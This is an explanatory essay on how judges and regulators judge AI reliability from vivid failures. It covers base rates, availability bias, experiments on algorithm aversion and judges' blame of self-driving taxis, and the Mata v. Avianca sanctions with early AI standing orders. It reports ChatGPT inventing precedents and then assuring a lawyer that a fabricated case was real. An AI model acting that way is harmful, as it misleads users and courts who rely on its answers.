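# How courts and regulators form trust judgments about AI from salient failures

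## Base rates, single failures and the instruments of courts and regulators

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system fails in public, courts, professional bodies and regulators soon have to say how far people may rely on such systems. For example, a judge orders lawyers to disclose any use of AI, a bar association publishes an opinion on professional duties, or a motor vehicle agency suspends a permit. Each of these acts rests on a judgment of trust, stated or not, which may reflect how often the systems fail or only how memorable one failure was.

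The standard example is a lawyer who asks a chatbot for precedents and files a brief citing several decisions that don't exist. *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in a New York federal court, made this failure famous. The judge can decide what happens to that lawyer on the facts of the case. But the judge can't tell from the brief how many other lawyers used a chatbot that month, how many of them filed something false, or whether the next AI-assisted brief deserves more suspicion than the last one. A judge who issues an order to everyone who will appear in that courtroom has to assume some answer to those questions, even if only tacitly.

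The missing figure is a base rate, which is how often an event happens among all the occasions on which it could have happened. For fabricated citations, which refer to legal authorities that do not exist, those occasions are all the filings that people prepared with AI, and their number is the denominator. Nobody catches every error, so the detection rate, the share of errors that someone notices and records, matters too. Most judges instead see a salient failure, a single error that is vivid, widely reported and easy to recall. Their response should be judged by its calibration, the match between how far people trust a system and how reliable it is. An order that treats every AI-assisted brief as suspect is badly calibrated if one brief in fifty thousand contains an invented case, but may be too mild if one in twenty does.

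### Why one case looms large

People seldom know the total number of cases when they estimate how often something happens. In *Availability*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1973) described a shortcut they called the availability heuristic, in which a person judges an event frequent or probable to the extent that instances of it come easily to mind. They treated it as reasonable, because frequent things are generally easier to recall than rare ones and people are good at sensing how much they could recall. In one of the paper's ten studies, subjects had seven seconds to guess how many words they could build from nine letters. Across the problems, the average guesses correlated at 0.96 with the number of words that subjects actually produced.

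But other things besides frequency make an instance easy to recall. In a study from the same paper, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. Of the 152, 105 chose the first position for most of the letters. All five are more common in the third position, but people can search their memory much more easily for words that begin with K. In a variant of the study, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

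Tversky and Kahneman's imaginary clinician is closer to the judge's position. When a patient complains of being tired of life, the clinician thinks back to earlier patients who attempted suicide, because those are the memorable ones. Nearly all of them were severely depressed. Only a minority of depressed patients attempt suicide, but the clinician may wrongly conclude from these memories that a severely depressed patient is likely to. A judge would make the same mistake by reasoning that, because most of the invented precedents they can recall came from chatbots, a filing that came from a chatbot probably contains invented precedents. Nearly all fabricated citations could come from AI even if only a tiny share of AI-assisted filings contain one.

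Availability can also lead people to underestimate risk. Tversky and Kahneman quote a study in which flood plain managers treated the worst flood in recent experience as the worst they needed to worry about. A regulator who has never seen a bad failure may trust a system too much for the same reason.

Judges may be more prone to this than most people, since their job is to decide the case in front of them. In *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued that a judge who makes a rule while settling a dispute will tend to treat that dispute as typical of everything the rule will cover. Schauer and the economist Richard Zeckhauser added in *The Trouble with Cases* (2009) that ordinary events rarely become disputes, ordinary disputes rarely become lawsuits, and ordinary lawsuits settle. The cases that reach an appeal court or a newspaper are therefore unusual even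 before people remember them selectively. Restaurant owners who heard about the verdict against McDonald's over hot coffee did not hear about the coffee lawsuits that judges threw out, or the billions of cups that hurt no one. Schauer and Zeckhauser found the same problem in legislatures and agencies that write rules after a notorious event, so moving a question from a court to a regulator does not by itself solve the problem.

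*Judges as Rulemakers*, an essay replying to Schauer, accepts the risk of bias but suggests that his overall verdict on judge-made law may be too severe. Schauer himself notes that some psychologists regard availability as a usually reliable guide that skilled people are right to use. His argument and the joint paper's also rely on findings borrowed from psychology and on examples such as libel law and hot coffee, rather than on measurements of judges at work. They give good reason to look for this bias in judges' orders about AI, but they don't establish that it is there.

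### How far one report should move an estimate

Some of this can be put in numbers. Suppose an AI tool makes a certain error with probability p each time someone uses it, that someone notices and reports any given error with probability d, and that people use the tool N times. A single use then produces a reported failure with probability pd and no report with probability 1 − pd. If the uses are independent, the chance of no report at all from N uses is (1 − pd)^N, and the chance of at least one is

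1 − (1 − pd)^N

A judge who has just heard of a failure may wonder whether the tool errs once in a thousand uses (p = 0.001) or once in ten (p = 0.1). The judge should ask how probable that news was under each hypothesis. The ratio of these two probabilities is the factor by which the news should shift the odds between the hypotheses.

Suppose the whole legal profession makes 100,000 AI-assisted filings and one error in ten comes to light (N = 100,000, d = 0.1). The low error rate would produce 10 reports on average, with about a 99.995% chance of at least one. The high rate would produce 1,000 on average, making at least one almost certain. The ratio of these two probabilities is about 1.00005, so a judge who thought the two rates equally likely before the first news story should still think so afterward.

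The judge in the next example knows of exactly ten AI-assisted filings in one courtroom and has checked every citation in them (N = 10, d = 1). At the low rate, the chance of finding at least one bad filing is 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1%. At the high rate, it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. One bad filing now favors the higher rate by about 65 to 1. Even a judge who had given the higher rate only a 1% chance beforehand should now give it about 40%.

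A brief that cites invented decisions should count more heavily against an AI tool if the judge learns of it from a small, fully checked sample than if the same brief is reported from a huge number of mostly unchecked filings. Among that many filings, someone would eventually report such a failure even if the tool's error rate were low, but a reliable tool would be unlikely to produce one in a small sample.

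A judge may of course know more than the bare fact that a failure occurred. A thousand reports from 100,000 filings would point to a very different tool from ten reports. Timing helps too: with one error in ten coming to light, the first report should arrive after about 100 uses at the high error rate and about 10,000 at the low one. But all of these inferences need N and d. A count of reports on its own fixes only the product of the three quantities, and ten reports are what one would expect from 100,000 filings at an error rate of 0.001 or from 10,000 filings at an error rate of 0.01, with the same detection rate. (Uses are not really independent, either. One careless lawyer may file five bad briefs in a row, which makes any count a rougher guide than the formula implies.)

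Researchers who track AI incidents face these unknowns too. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out that a raw count mixes people's propensity to report, the scale of use (which they call exposure) and the frequency of harm per unit of exposure. To separate these, they first ask a question in a fixed form: among certain subjects with a certain exposure, how many harmful events occur per period? For the courts, the question might be how many of the briefs that lawyers drafted with AI and filed in US federal courts cite a nonexistent case per year. Recorded incidents then give a minimum for the number of events, while exposure usually has to be estimated from surveys and other partial sources. Where the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate. The two error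 rates in the worked cases differ by a factor of exactly 100, which puts them at that limit.

The detection rate, like the denominator, is unstable. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports, warns that such data typically reflect how people report incidents more than how often incidents occur. A single prolific volunteer often supplies most of the reports on an incident, and one such volunteer described stopping when further articles added nothing new or time ran out. Detection also varies with the kind of harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 AI incidents involving children, notes that its method favors acute, legally visible and alarming events, and probably undercounts slow ones such as growing dependence on a chatbot.

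A fabricated citation is easy to detect, because anyone with access to a legal database can look for the case and fail to find it. A brief that cites a real decision but misstates its holding takes much longer to expose, because somebody has to read the decision. Judges therefore probably learn of a larger share of fabricated citations than of misstated holdings.

### What a single failure does show

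A single failure can be excellent evidence of how a tool fails, even though it is poor evidence of how often. One brief with invented precedents proves that a language model can produce a case name, court, date and page reference for a decision that no court issued, convincingly enough for a lawyer to sign the brief. That conclusion holds regardless of how many other briefs the model helped write. It also applies, with some caution, to other tools that generate text in the same way, but not to a tool that only retrieves documents from a fixed collection.

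The failure also provides evidence about the safeguards. If a false citation got past the lawyer who signed the brief and a supervising partner, those checks did not work that time, and a court can ask why without knowing how many briefs passed through them. The case also shows how severe such a failure can be, though the next one may be worse. The harm can include wasted hours for the other side, damage to the client's claim, and perhaps a ruling that relies on law that doesn't exist.

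This kind of evidence becomes less informative with repetition. The first demonstration that chatbots invent cases showed that the failure was possible, but the fiftieth adds almost nothing about the mechanism. It is useful only for estimating how often the failure happens, which requires a denominator. Evidence that a failure can happen is easily mistaken for evidence that it is common. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, recount how the AI Incident Database published a blog post stating that deepfake-enabled fraud "is now a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* ran an article whose headline treated this collection of incidents as evidence of prevalence, attributing to a "study" the finding that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale.

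### Acting at a low base rate

A precaution against a rare failure can be worthwhile if the harm is large enough. If the precaution prevents the harm entirely, it is worthwhile when the probability of the harm times the loss exceeds the cost of the precaution. For example, if checking the citations in a brief takes 20 dollars' worth of time, and an undetected fabrication costs the court and the other side 5,000 dollars, checking is worthwhile when more than one brief in 250 contains a fabrication. If the failure would instead kill someone, and the regulator values a life at 10 million dollars, a 20-dollar precaution is worthwhile at any probability above two in a million.

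When harms are very rare, good data on them arrive late. If a system has run n times without a failure, and someone would have noticed any failure, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out a rate of one in a million therefore takes about three million runs without a failure. An agency that insisted on knowing the base rate before acting would have to let the public be exposed to the system during those runs.

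The argument is stronger when the harm is irreversible. An agency can restore a permit but can't undo a death, so pausing first and measuring afterwards is often the less harmful mistake. This favors temporary measures, or ones that loosen as the figures come in, over permanent bans.

Schauer and Zeckhauser accept that deliberate over-regulation is sometimes the only effective way to control improbable events with serious consequences. They object to policymakers believing that the rare event is typical. They also stress that caution can cause harm, as when a doctor declines to attempt a risky operation that might have saved a patient's life. An appeal to severity needs some rough idea of probability, since otherwise any imaginable harm would justify any restriction. Most fabricated citations have less serious consequences, because a judge can strike the brief and make the lawyer pay. But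 a person who stays in prison because of a ruling based on invented law loses time that no court can return.

Timing alone therefore does not prove bias. A judge who issues an order a week after reading about an invented precedent may have overestimated how common such failures are, or may have no view on frequency and have simply learned that the failure is possible and easy to check for. The two cases differ in the content of the order, above all how much it burdens people who use AI carefully, and in whether the judge revisits it when better figures appear.

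### The instruments

American federal courts had a rule that covers invented precedents long before chatbots existed. Rule 11 of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* requires a lawyer, or a party without one (a "pro se" litigant), to sign every pleading, written motion and other paper. Whoever presents the paper certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal contentions have support in existing law or in a nonfrivolous argument for changing the law. This duty applies regardless of where a citation came from, and good faith does not excuse a signer who never checked. In *Business Guides v. Chromatic* (1991), Justice O'Connor's opinion for the US Supreme Court applied an objective standard of reasonable inquiry even to clients who sign papers alongside their lawyers.

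A judge who suspects a breach can order the lawyer to explain, and can impose a sanction after notice and a chance to respond. The other side can also ask for a sanction, but must first give the signer 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper. The sanction must be limited to what suffices to deter a repeat by the offender or "comparable conduct by others similarly situated". A judge can find a breach without any opinion about AI, but that last phrase lets the judge look beyond the case at hand when setting the penalty, so an impression of how common the problem is can affect it.

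It is less clear whether Rule 11 is enough in practice. Richmond (2025) observes in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* that lawyers often sign court papers without considering what signing means. That is the best argument for additional instruments that remind them what it means, and several exist.

| Instrument | Who issues it | What must come first | Usual speed |
|---|---|---|---|
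| Sanction | The judge in the case | Notice and a chance to respond | Weeks to months |
| Standing order | One judge, for that judge's cases | Nothing | Days |
| Local rule | A district court | Public notice and comment | Months |
| National rule | The Supreme Court, subject to a veto by Congress | At least seven stages of comment and review | Two to three years |
| Ethics opinion | A bar association or its ethics committee | Committee study and drafting | Months |
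| Suspension of a permit | A licensing agency | A finding of danger or breach | Days to weeks |
| Product recall | The manufacturer, or a safety agency by order | A finding that the product is defective | Weeks to years |

The quickest way for a court to turn one failure into a general requirement is a standing order, a judge's own instruction that applies to every case before that judge. Standing orders on AI usually require people either to disclose that they used AI in a filing or to certify that they have checked the filing, or the parts that AI generated. The certification requirement comes close to repeating what a signature under Rule 11 already certifies. Standing orders were already common before courts applied them to AI. In February 2023, shortly before *Mata* became news, federal judge J. Campbell Barker went through the websites of all 94 federal district courts and found that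 434 of 603 active judges (72%) had at least one standing order on some subject. A judge can issue one without inviting comment or getting outside approval. However, a judge cannot punish a breach unless the person had actual notice of the requirement in that particular case, and posting the order online does not count as actual notice.

A whole district court moves more slowly because Congress requires it to give public notice and take comments before it adopts a local rule. A council of judges for the wider region can also strike the rule down. Barker notes that courts cannot avoid this process by calling a district-wide requirement an "order".

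National rules are even slower. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Overview for the Bench, Bar, and Public*, a proposal goes through an advisory committee, normally six months of public comment with hearings, the advisory committee again, a standing committee, the Judicial Conference (the federal judiciary's policymaking body), the Supreme Court and finally Congress, which has at least seven months to object. The process usually takes two to three years, although the committees can shorten it when the need is urgent. At that pace, a rule proposed in the summer of 2023 would have taken effect in December 2025 at the earliest. The longer process does let people use comments and hearings to raise cases that never made the news, which a judge drafting a standing order alone might not learn about.

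Ethics opinions interpret the existing rules of professional conduct and are generally advisory, so they change what careful lawyers do without creating a new offense.

Product regulators have the bluntest tools, since they can take a system out of use altogether through a suspension or recall. They can also require companies to report how much their systems are used, which courts mostly cannot do. California requires every company that tests self-driving cars on public roads to report its collisions, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles also records the miles the cars drive autonomously. Abraham and colleagues used those records as a rare benchmark of true incident rates, because they make it possible to calculate collisions per mile rather than count news reports.

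## Experiments on how people and judges react to machine errors

Psychologists, economists and legal scholars have tested whether people let a machine's error rate guide their judgment. They show participants the machine's mistakes, sometimes alongside its true error rate, and ask what they would now expect, pay or award. In one pair of experiments, the participants were 967 sitting judges.

### Losing confidence after an error

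In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people choose whether to tie their pay to the future predictions of a human forecaster or a statistical algorithm. People who had first watched the algorithm make predictions, including errors, had less confidence in it and chose it less often, even if they had also seen it outperform the human. People lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in the human after seeing them make the same mistake. Not knowing how often each forecaster was wrong can't explain this result, because people who had watched both could compare their records and often still turned down the better one.

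People often favor algorithms when they haven't just watched one fail. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments. Lay people who estimated quantities from a picture or forecast the popularity of songs followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm. This preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who make forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Judges are also experienced professionals who would be comparing a machine's work with their own, so they may be skeptical too, although judging is a different job from forecasting.

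Preferences also vary a good deal between people. According to *In Praise of Computation*, people divide about equally when simply choosing between a human and an algorithm. After learning something about the algorithm, many move toward it, and many others don't move at all. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), a follow-up to their first paper, that people will use an algorithm they know to be imperfect if they can adjust its forecasts even slightly. A lawyer who drafts with a chatbot can edit every line, but the judge receives the finished brief and, on this evidence, might be less forgiving than the lawyer.

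There is little recent work on officials. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) compares people at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, with the general public on a task with AI advice. The West Point group rejected correct advice 44.4% of the time and the public 45.1%, a difference well within chance. The selection and training of future officers did not make them less likely to reject correct advice. But the measure is narrow, since people may reject good advice for reasons unrelated to an earlier failure.

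### From one algorithm to the next

A court order about AI usually covers much more than the product that failed. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, examined this kind of generalization in 13 preregistered studies (with plans fixed before data collection) involving 3,724 participants. People who read about a failure generalized more from one algorithm to another than from one person to another, a difference the researchers call algorithmic transference.

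In the first study, 205 people read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose state-allotted home care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32 after a recalculation, without explanation. Half the participants read that an algorithm had done the recalculation, and half read that a person had. Everyone then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, working for Kentucky was to get such calculations wrong. The table gives average ratings from this and later studies, on a scale from 1 (unlikely to make errors) to 7 (likely).

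| What participants read about | Rating of another algorithm | Rating of another person |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in care hours, Arkansas | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Benefit errors in the UK (nationally representative US sample) | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| False fraud accusation, Michigan (people in technology fields) | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Unemployment benefits, with an overall error rate stated | 5.44 | 4.77 |
| The same case, new participants | 5.28 | 4.39 |
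| The same case, plus a note that states' algorithms differ | 4.64 | 4.45 |
| Disability benefits, new algorithm decides alone | 5.39 | 4.60 |
| Disability benefits, new algorithm assists a person who decides | 4.30 | 4.60 |

The gap in the first three rows is about half a point, or roughly 0.35 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual answers spread). It is modest but consistent, and it was just as large among people who worked or trained in technology.

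Longoni and colleagues attribute the gap to social categorization. People tend to see members of groups they don't belong to as more alike than members of their own. In a preliminary survey, respondents rated how far various agents belonged to the same group as themselves, and gave humans 5.34 out of 7 and algorithms 1.86. If all algorithms seem much the same, one failure appears to reveal something about all of them. In the unemployment study, participants rated the algorithms as more similar to one another than the people were (5.60 against 4.46), and this perception statistically accounted for most of the gap in expected failures. Participants who scored high on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms generalized as much as those who scored low.

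The effect disappeared when people read a note explaining that different states hire different contractors, so their algorithms have little in common. It also disappeared when a person had the final say. By contrast, people who reported more discomfort with new technology generalized more.

The effect also extended to what people said they would do. Parents who read about an algorithm's failure were less inclined to apply for family benefits from their own state if it used an algorithm. In another study, people who read that a police department's algorithm had failed rated their trust in a second department that used an algorithm at 2.52 out of 7. The rating was 4.02 when a person had failed and the second department employed a person.

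The unemployment study is especially relevant because it gave participants a base rate. They read that 35 to 40% of benefit calculations are inaccurate, and still expected worse of the next algorithm than of the next person. But the figure covered all calculations, so a participant could accept it and still believe that algorithms did worse than average. The rating scale is also vague, because an agent that gets a third of its cases wrong is "likely to make wrong calculations". The study therefore shows that an overall error rate did not remove the gap between expectations of algorithms and of people, but it can't show how wrong anyone's expectations were.

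Whether transference is an error depends on how similar the systems are. Benefit algorithms from separate contractors may share almost nothing, but several legal chatbots may run on the same underlying model, so a judge who has seen one invent a case has some reason to worry about the others. However, an order that covers all "artificial intelligence" also covers tools that only retrieve real decisions. The note about contractors suggests that a few sentences on how the tools differ might have led the judge to narrow the order.

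Human oversight is less reassuring to courts than it was to the participants. The participants read about an algorithm that had failed without human supervision, then judged one that a person supervised. In a fabricated citation case, the judge has just seen a person fail to catch the AI's errors.

### Failures at tasks people find easy

An invented citation may also be an especially damaging error. The economists Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people judge an AI system by the standards that work for other people. Failing an easy problem is strong evidence that a pupil has low ability. If strong pupils fail it 1% of the time and weak pupils 20%, one failure favors "weak" by 20 to 1. On a hard problem that strong pupils fail 60% of the time and weak pupils 90%, a failure favors "weak" by only 1.5 to 1.

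This reasoning breaks down if the tasks that are easy for people are not the ones that are easy for the machine. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that a person attributes to a task for AI as

λδ_H + (1 − λ)δ_A

where δ_H is the task's difficulty for humans, δ_A is its difficulty for the AI, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree of what they call human projection. With λ at 0, a person judges the AI by its own strengths and weaknesses. With λ at 1, the person treats it as if it were human.

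In one experiment, people and ChatGPT 3.5 (August 2023 version) answered 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests. ChatGPT got 82% right and the average person 67%. The difficulty of a problem for people was almost no help in predicting whether ChatGPT would fail it. But 911 participants, who received small payments for accurately predicting its answers, expected it to succeed on about 90% of the problems easiest for people and 65% of the hardest.

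The participants then estimated the chance that ChatGPT would solve one more hard problem. Some learned that it had failed a different problem, and revised their estimate. Their confidence fell further when the failed problem was easy for humans. The published regression implies that it fell about five percentage points more after a failure on the easy problem used than on the hard one. For participants judging a human, the difference was about eleven points. So people didn't penalize ChatGPT more than a person for failing something easy, but they were wrong to treat its easy failures as more revealing than its hard ones, because for this system they weren't.

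Projecting human difficulty onto AI can also make people trust it too much. In another experiment, participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a human or an AI, and saw each time whether their choice succeeded. Humans did better on the easy problems (78% against 66%) and the AI did better on the hard ones (66% against 23%). Even after this feedback, 34% of participants chose the AI for both kinds when it had a name and a humanlike presentation, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". The groups were small (59 and 58 people), but participants in a larger earlier sample were also less likely to choose the AI for both kinds when it was a black box. Someone who projects sees a chatbot write a fluent legal argument, which is hard for people, and assumes that it can also do easier things, such as citing real cases. This habit could lead a lawyer to trust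 a chatbot too much before it makes an error, and could also make a judge too suspicious of it afterward.

The third test used real errors by Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions from a set of human-vetted answers. Dewey sometimes picks the answer to a different question. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents three useful answers followed by two useless ones. For half the parents, the useless answers were understandable mistakes, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the user had asked which brand to buy. The other half saw stranger mistakes, such as a discussion of baby food brands in reply to the same question. Other parents had rated both kinds as equally useless. The strange errors reduced trust by 75% more than the understandable ones. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who saw strange errors chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting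 articles, compared with 49% of those who saw understandable ones. Within three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second had used the chatbot.

Citing a real case is one of the easiest tasks in legal work. A careful lawyer may misread a precedent or miss a later decision that overruled it, but hardly ever cites a case that no court decided, because the lawyer copies the name and page number from a document. If a person cited a nonexistent case without using AI, a judge would suspect fraud or gross incompetence and would be right to doubt the rest of the brief. A language model without access to a database composes the reference from patterns in its training text, which are a poor guide to the page number of an obscure decision, so it may get a citation wrong and still summarize a contract well.

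A judge who finds an invented citation is wrong to infer from it how well the tool does quite different work. The judge can reasonably doubt the tool's other citations, as well as its quotations and docket numbers, which it generates in the same way. The citation also reflects on the lawyer, because looking up a case takes a minute and failing to do so is good evidence of carelessness, whatever else the software can do.

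In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), participants said they were less willing to reuse an AI agent after a hallucination (invented content) than after an ordinary factual error.

A newer experiment casts some doubt on the importance of easy failures. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. Each participant saw one, three or five failures, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, each worth 50 cents if the tool succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Participants who had seen easy failures bid 23 cents on average and those who had seen hard ones bid 25, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment could reliably detect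 only gaps of about five cents or more, so a smaller effect may exist. Easy failures did lower what people said they expected from AI in general.

The two sets of results may differ because participants saw different information. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants revised their estimates after a single failure, while Anthis and colleagues showed theirs ten attempts and then a summary with the percentage of errors. People who were shown the error rate may have had less need to draw conclusions from the kind of error. However, their bids did not follow the rate very closely. A bidder who took the rate at face value and didn't mind risk would have offered 45, 35 and 25 cents, a drop of 20 cents, but actual bids dropped by 6 cents. Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so doubts about their own skill may explain part of the difference.

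### Sitting judges and a self-driving taxi

Almost all of this evidence comes from people recruited online. For *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), Rachlinski and Wistrich instead studied judges at training conferences in the United States and Canada. They estimate that over 90% of the judges present took part, so the sample isn't limited to judges interested in technology.

The judges read about a taxi that hit a pedestrian after glare from a mirrored building interfered with either a human driver's vision or a fully self-driving car's sensors. The same company owned both kinds of taxi. All the judges read that research and experience showed the two kinds to have "similar accident rates", so they had base rates that favored neither kind.

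In the first experiment, with 531 judges, the pedestrian was jaywalking and had glanced at her phone. When dividing the fault between her and the taxi, the judges assigned an average of 52% to the self-driving taxi and 43% to the human-driven one. The gap is about 0.37 standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistic, which is close to what Longoni and colleagues found among lay people on a different question. In the states concerned, an injured person who bears more than half the fault recovers nothing. The pedestrian would have recovered something under 67% of the judges' allocations if the taxi drove itself, and under 51% if a person drove.

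In Minnesota and Texas, where the human driver had a name, the share of fault judges assigned varied by driver: 39% to Brad, 43% to DeShawn and 47% to Bonnie. They assigned 52% to the self-driving taxi, significantly more than to either man but not significantly more than to Bonnie.

In the second experiment, 436 judges were asked to set damages for pain and suffering. The company had already accepted full liability, and the injuries were described in identical words. The average award was 29% higher against the self-driving taxi ($330,000) than against the human-driven one ($256,000). The median was $100,000 in both groups, and the averages differed because of awards at the extremes. When the taxi drove itself, 6% of judges awarded nothing, compared with 13% when a person drove. Awards of a million dollars or more were also more common for the self-driving taxi (13% against 9%), but that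 difference alone could be due to chance. An analysis of the whole distribution found a significant effect. More than a fifth of the judges gave no figure, and many of them said they had too little information.

Rachlinski and Wistrich conclude that judges are biased against autonomous vehicles. The damages are stronger evidence of bias than the findings on fault, since compensation should depend on the injury. Two kinds of car can have the same accident rate and still deserve different shares of blame for a particular accident, and Rachlinski and Wistrich accept that a judge might reasonably think worse of engineers who tested a system badly than of a driver dazzled for a moment. They also note that some judges may have imagined a harder impact from the autonomous vehicle, because human drivers often brake at the last second. The experiments can't separate these explanations from a simple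 dislike of machines. The judges also heard no arguments from lawyers.

Unlike that taxi, which had no driver, an AI-assisted brief has a lawyer in charge of it. Rachlinski and Wistrich review several studies of accidents in which a person and an automated system shared control. Participants tended to blame the person at least as much as the machine. If that carries over to the courtroom, judges will mostly blame the lawyer, but they could still distrust AI in later briefs.

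### From one judge to an institution

Courts and agencies have procedures that an individual answering a survey lacks, but these may not correct individual bias. A panel averages out biases that differ among its members, but if every member gives a machine nine points too much blame, so will the panel. To correct a shared bias, the members have to notice it and discuss it.

Rachlinski and Wistrich recommend slower decisions, feedback and written opinions, and report that judges can sometimes avoid a bias if they know about it and badly want to. They did not test written opinions in these experiments. In an earlier study with the legal scholar Chris Guthrie, they found that giving an explanation did not make judges rely less on misleading intuitions. A written reason may still be useful afterwards if an appeal court or a critic checks it against the facts.

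Of the instruments courts use, the standing order most resembles the experiments, because a single judge can issue one soon after reading about a failure. Local and national rules require public comment, which gives lawyers and software companies a chance to explain how tools differ. In the unemployment study, that kind of information removed transference. Commenters can also submit error rates, though the bids for the diagram tool suggest that people adjust to a rate less than they should. A longer process also allows more public pressure, and the public reacts the same way the participants did.

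Being able to reverse a decision helps only if new evidence keeps arriving. In Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematical model of adoption, refusing to use AI is always a stable outcome, however good the AI is, because someone who never uses it never sees it succeed. A judge who bans AI from filings is in much the same position. The only AI-assisted briefs that come to light after the ban are those that broke it, often because they contain errors. If people comply with a disclosure requirement instead, the court can also identify and count the AI-assisted briefs that contain no errors.

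## Mata v. Avianca and the first standing orders, 2023 to 2024

In February 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca moved the case to federal court and, in January 2023, asked Judge P. Kevin Castel to dismiss it, arguing that Mata had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs injuries on international flights. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, could not practice in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the papers while Schwartz did the legal work. Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, dated June 22, 2023, describes what happened next.

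### The missing cases

Schwartz wanted precedents holding that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for such claims. His firm's research subscription gave him little access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he had never used and took for a kind of "super search engine". He first asked it to argue the point, and it did so without citing any cases. He then asked it to "show me more cases" and made similar requests, and the chatbot, as Castel put it, "complied by making them up". Schwartz cited the cases from ChatGPT's excerpts without having the full text of any. LoDuca checked the document for style but read none of the decisions, and he signed it under penalty of perjury on March 1, 2023.

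Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases, and listed seven of them. Schwartz read this but LoDuca didn't, and neither withdrew anything. Castel searched for the cases himself without success. On April 11 and 12 he ordered LoDuca to file copies of nine decisions. LoDuca asked for more time, falsely saying that he was on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was going away. On April 25 LoDuca swore to an affidavit that Schwartz had written. LoDuca attached what purported to be eight of the decisions, some only as excerpts, and said he couldn't find the ninth.

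One of the eight was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. It begins as a claim over a man's death and turns into a different man's complaint about an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish", and the appeals court named in the opinion confirmed that it had not decided the case. *Varghese* cited six decisions that did not exist, at least not as cited, and several real ones that were irrelevant to the point. Apart from one case and part of another, the real authorities in the March filing didn't support its arguments either.

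On May 4 Castel ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not be sanctioned. Schwartz did not admit until May 25 that the cases came from ChatGPT. He said that he had used it to "supplement" his research, but at a hearing on June 8 he conceded that it had been his research. He also submitted screenshots in which he asked the chatbot whether *Varghese* was real and it answered yes. He first implied that this answer had misled him, but later said that he had already suspected the truth and that the answer confirmed his suspicion.

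### What Castel punished

Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a single penalty of $5,000. They also had to send his decision to Mata and to every judge falsely named as having written the invented opinions. He did not punish them for using AI, and wrote that there is "nothing inherently improper" about getting help from a reliable AI tool.

Castel sanctioned the lawyers for bad faith, not for the false citations alone. Under the case law that bound him, a judge who raises sanctions without a request from the other side must find subjective bad faith, because the lawyer has had no 21-day period to withdraw the paper. Avianca had made no such request, so Schwartz's "poor and sloppy research" would not have been enough. Castel found that Schwartz acted in bad faith afterward, when he looked for *Varghese*, failed to find it, kept quiet and then misdescribed his research. He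 found bad faith by LoDuca too, who had lied about the vacation and sworn to an affidavit he knew nothing about. Castel also held that LoDuca acted in bad faith by signing the March filing without any inquiry, so the original failure to check did count against him. Castel wrote that "the record now would look quite different" if the lawyers had owned up when Avianca or the court first questioned the cases.

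Castel drew only conclusions that a single case can support. His decision did not require a view on how often ChatGPT invents cases, and he did not offer one. He had earlier called the situation unprecedented. He thought the lawyers unlikely to repeat their conduct, partly because of the publicity, and set a penalty he considered sufficient to deter them and others.

The case soon became much better known than a $5,000 penalty would suggest. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts that Castel attached the text of *Varghese* to his decision, with a watermarked instruction not to cite it. The two main legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, at first loaded that text with working links, some of which led to other fake cases, but replaced it with an image within a few days. Other courts had cited *Mata* 289 times by June 2026, according to Lexis.

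### Starr's certificate

The *New York Times* reported the story on May 27, 2023. Three days later, Judge Brantley Starr of the federal district court in northern Texas posted the first standing order on generative AI (systems that produce new text or images). Castel had not yet held his hearing or found bad faith.

Starr required everyone appearing before him to file a certificate attesting either that "no portion of any filing will be ..." or that a human being would check whatever it drafted, using "print reporters or traditional legal databases". He would strike any filing from a person who did not provide the certificate. The version of the order first reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Requires All Lawyers to File Certificates* addressed only attorneys, and Starr later added self-represented litigants.

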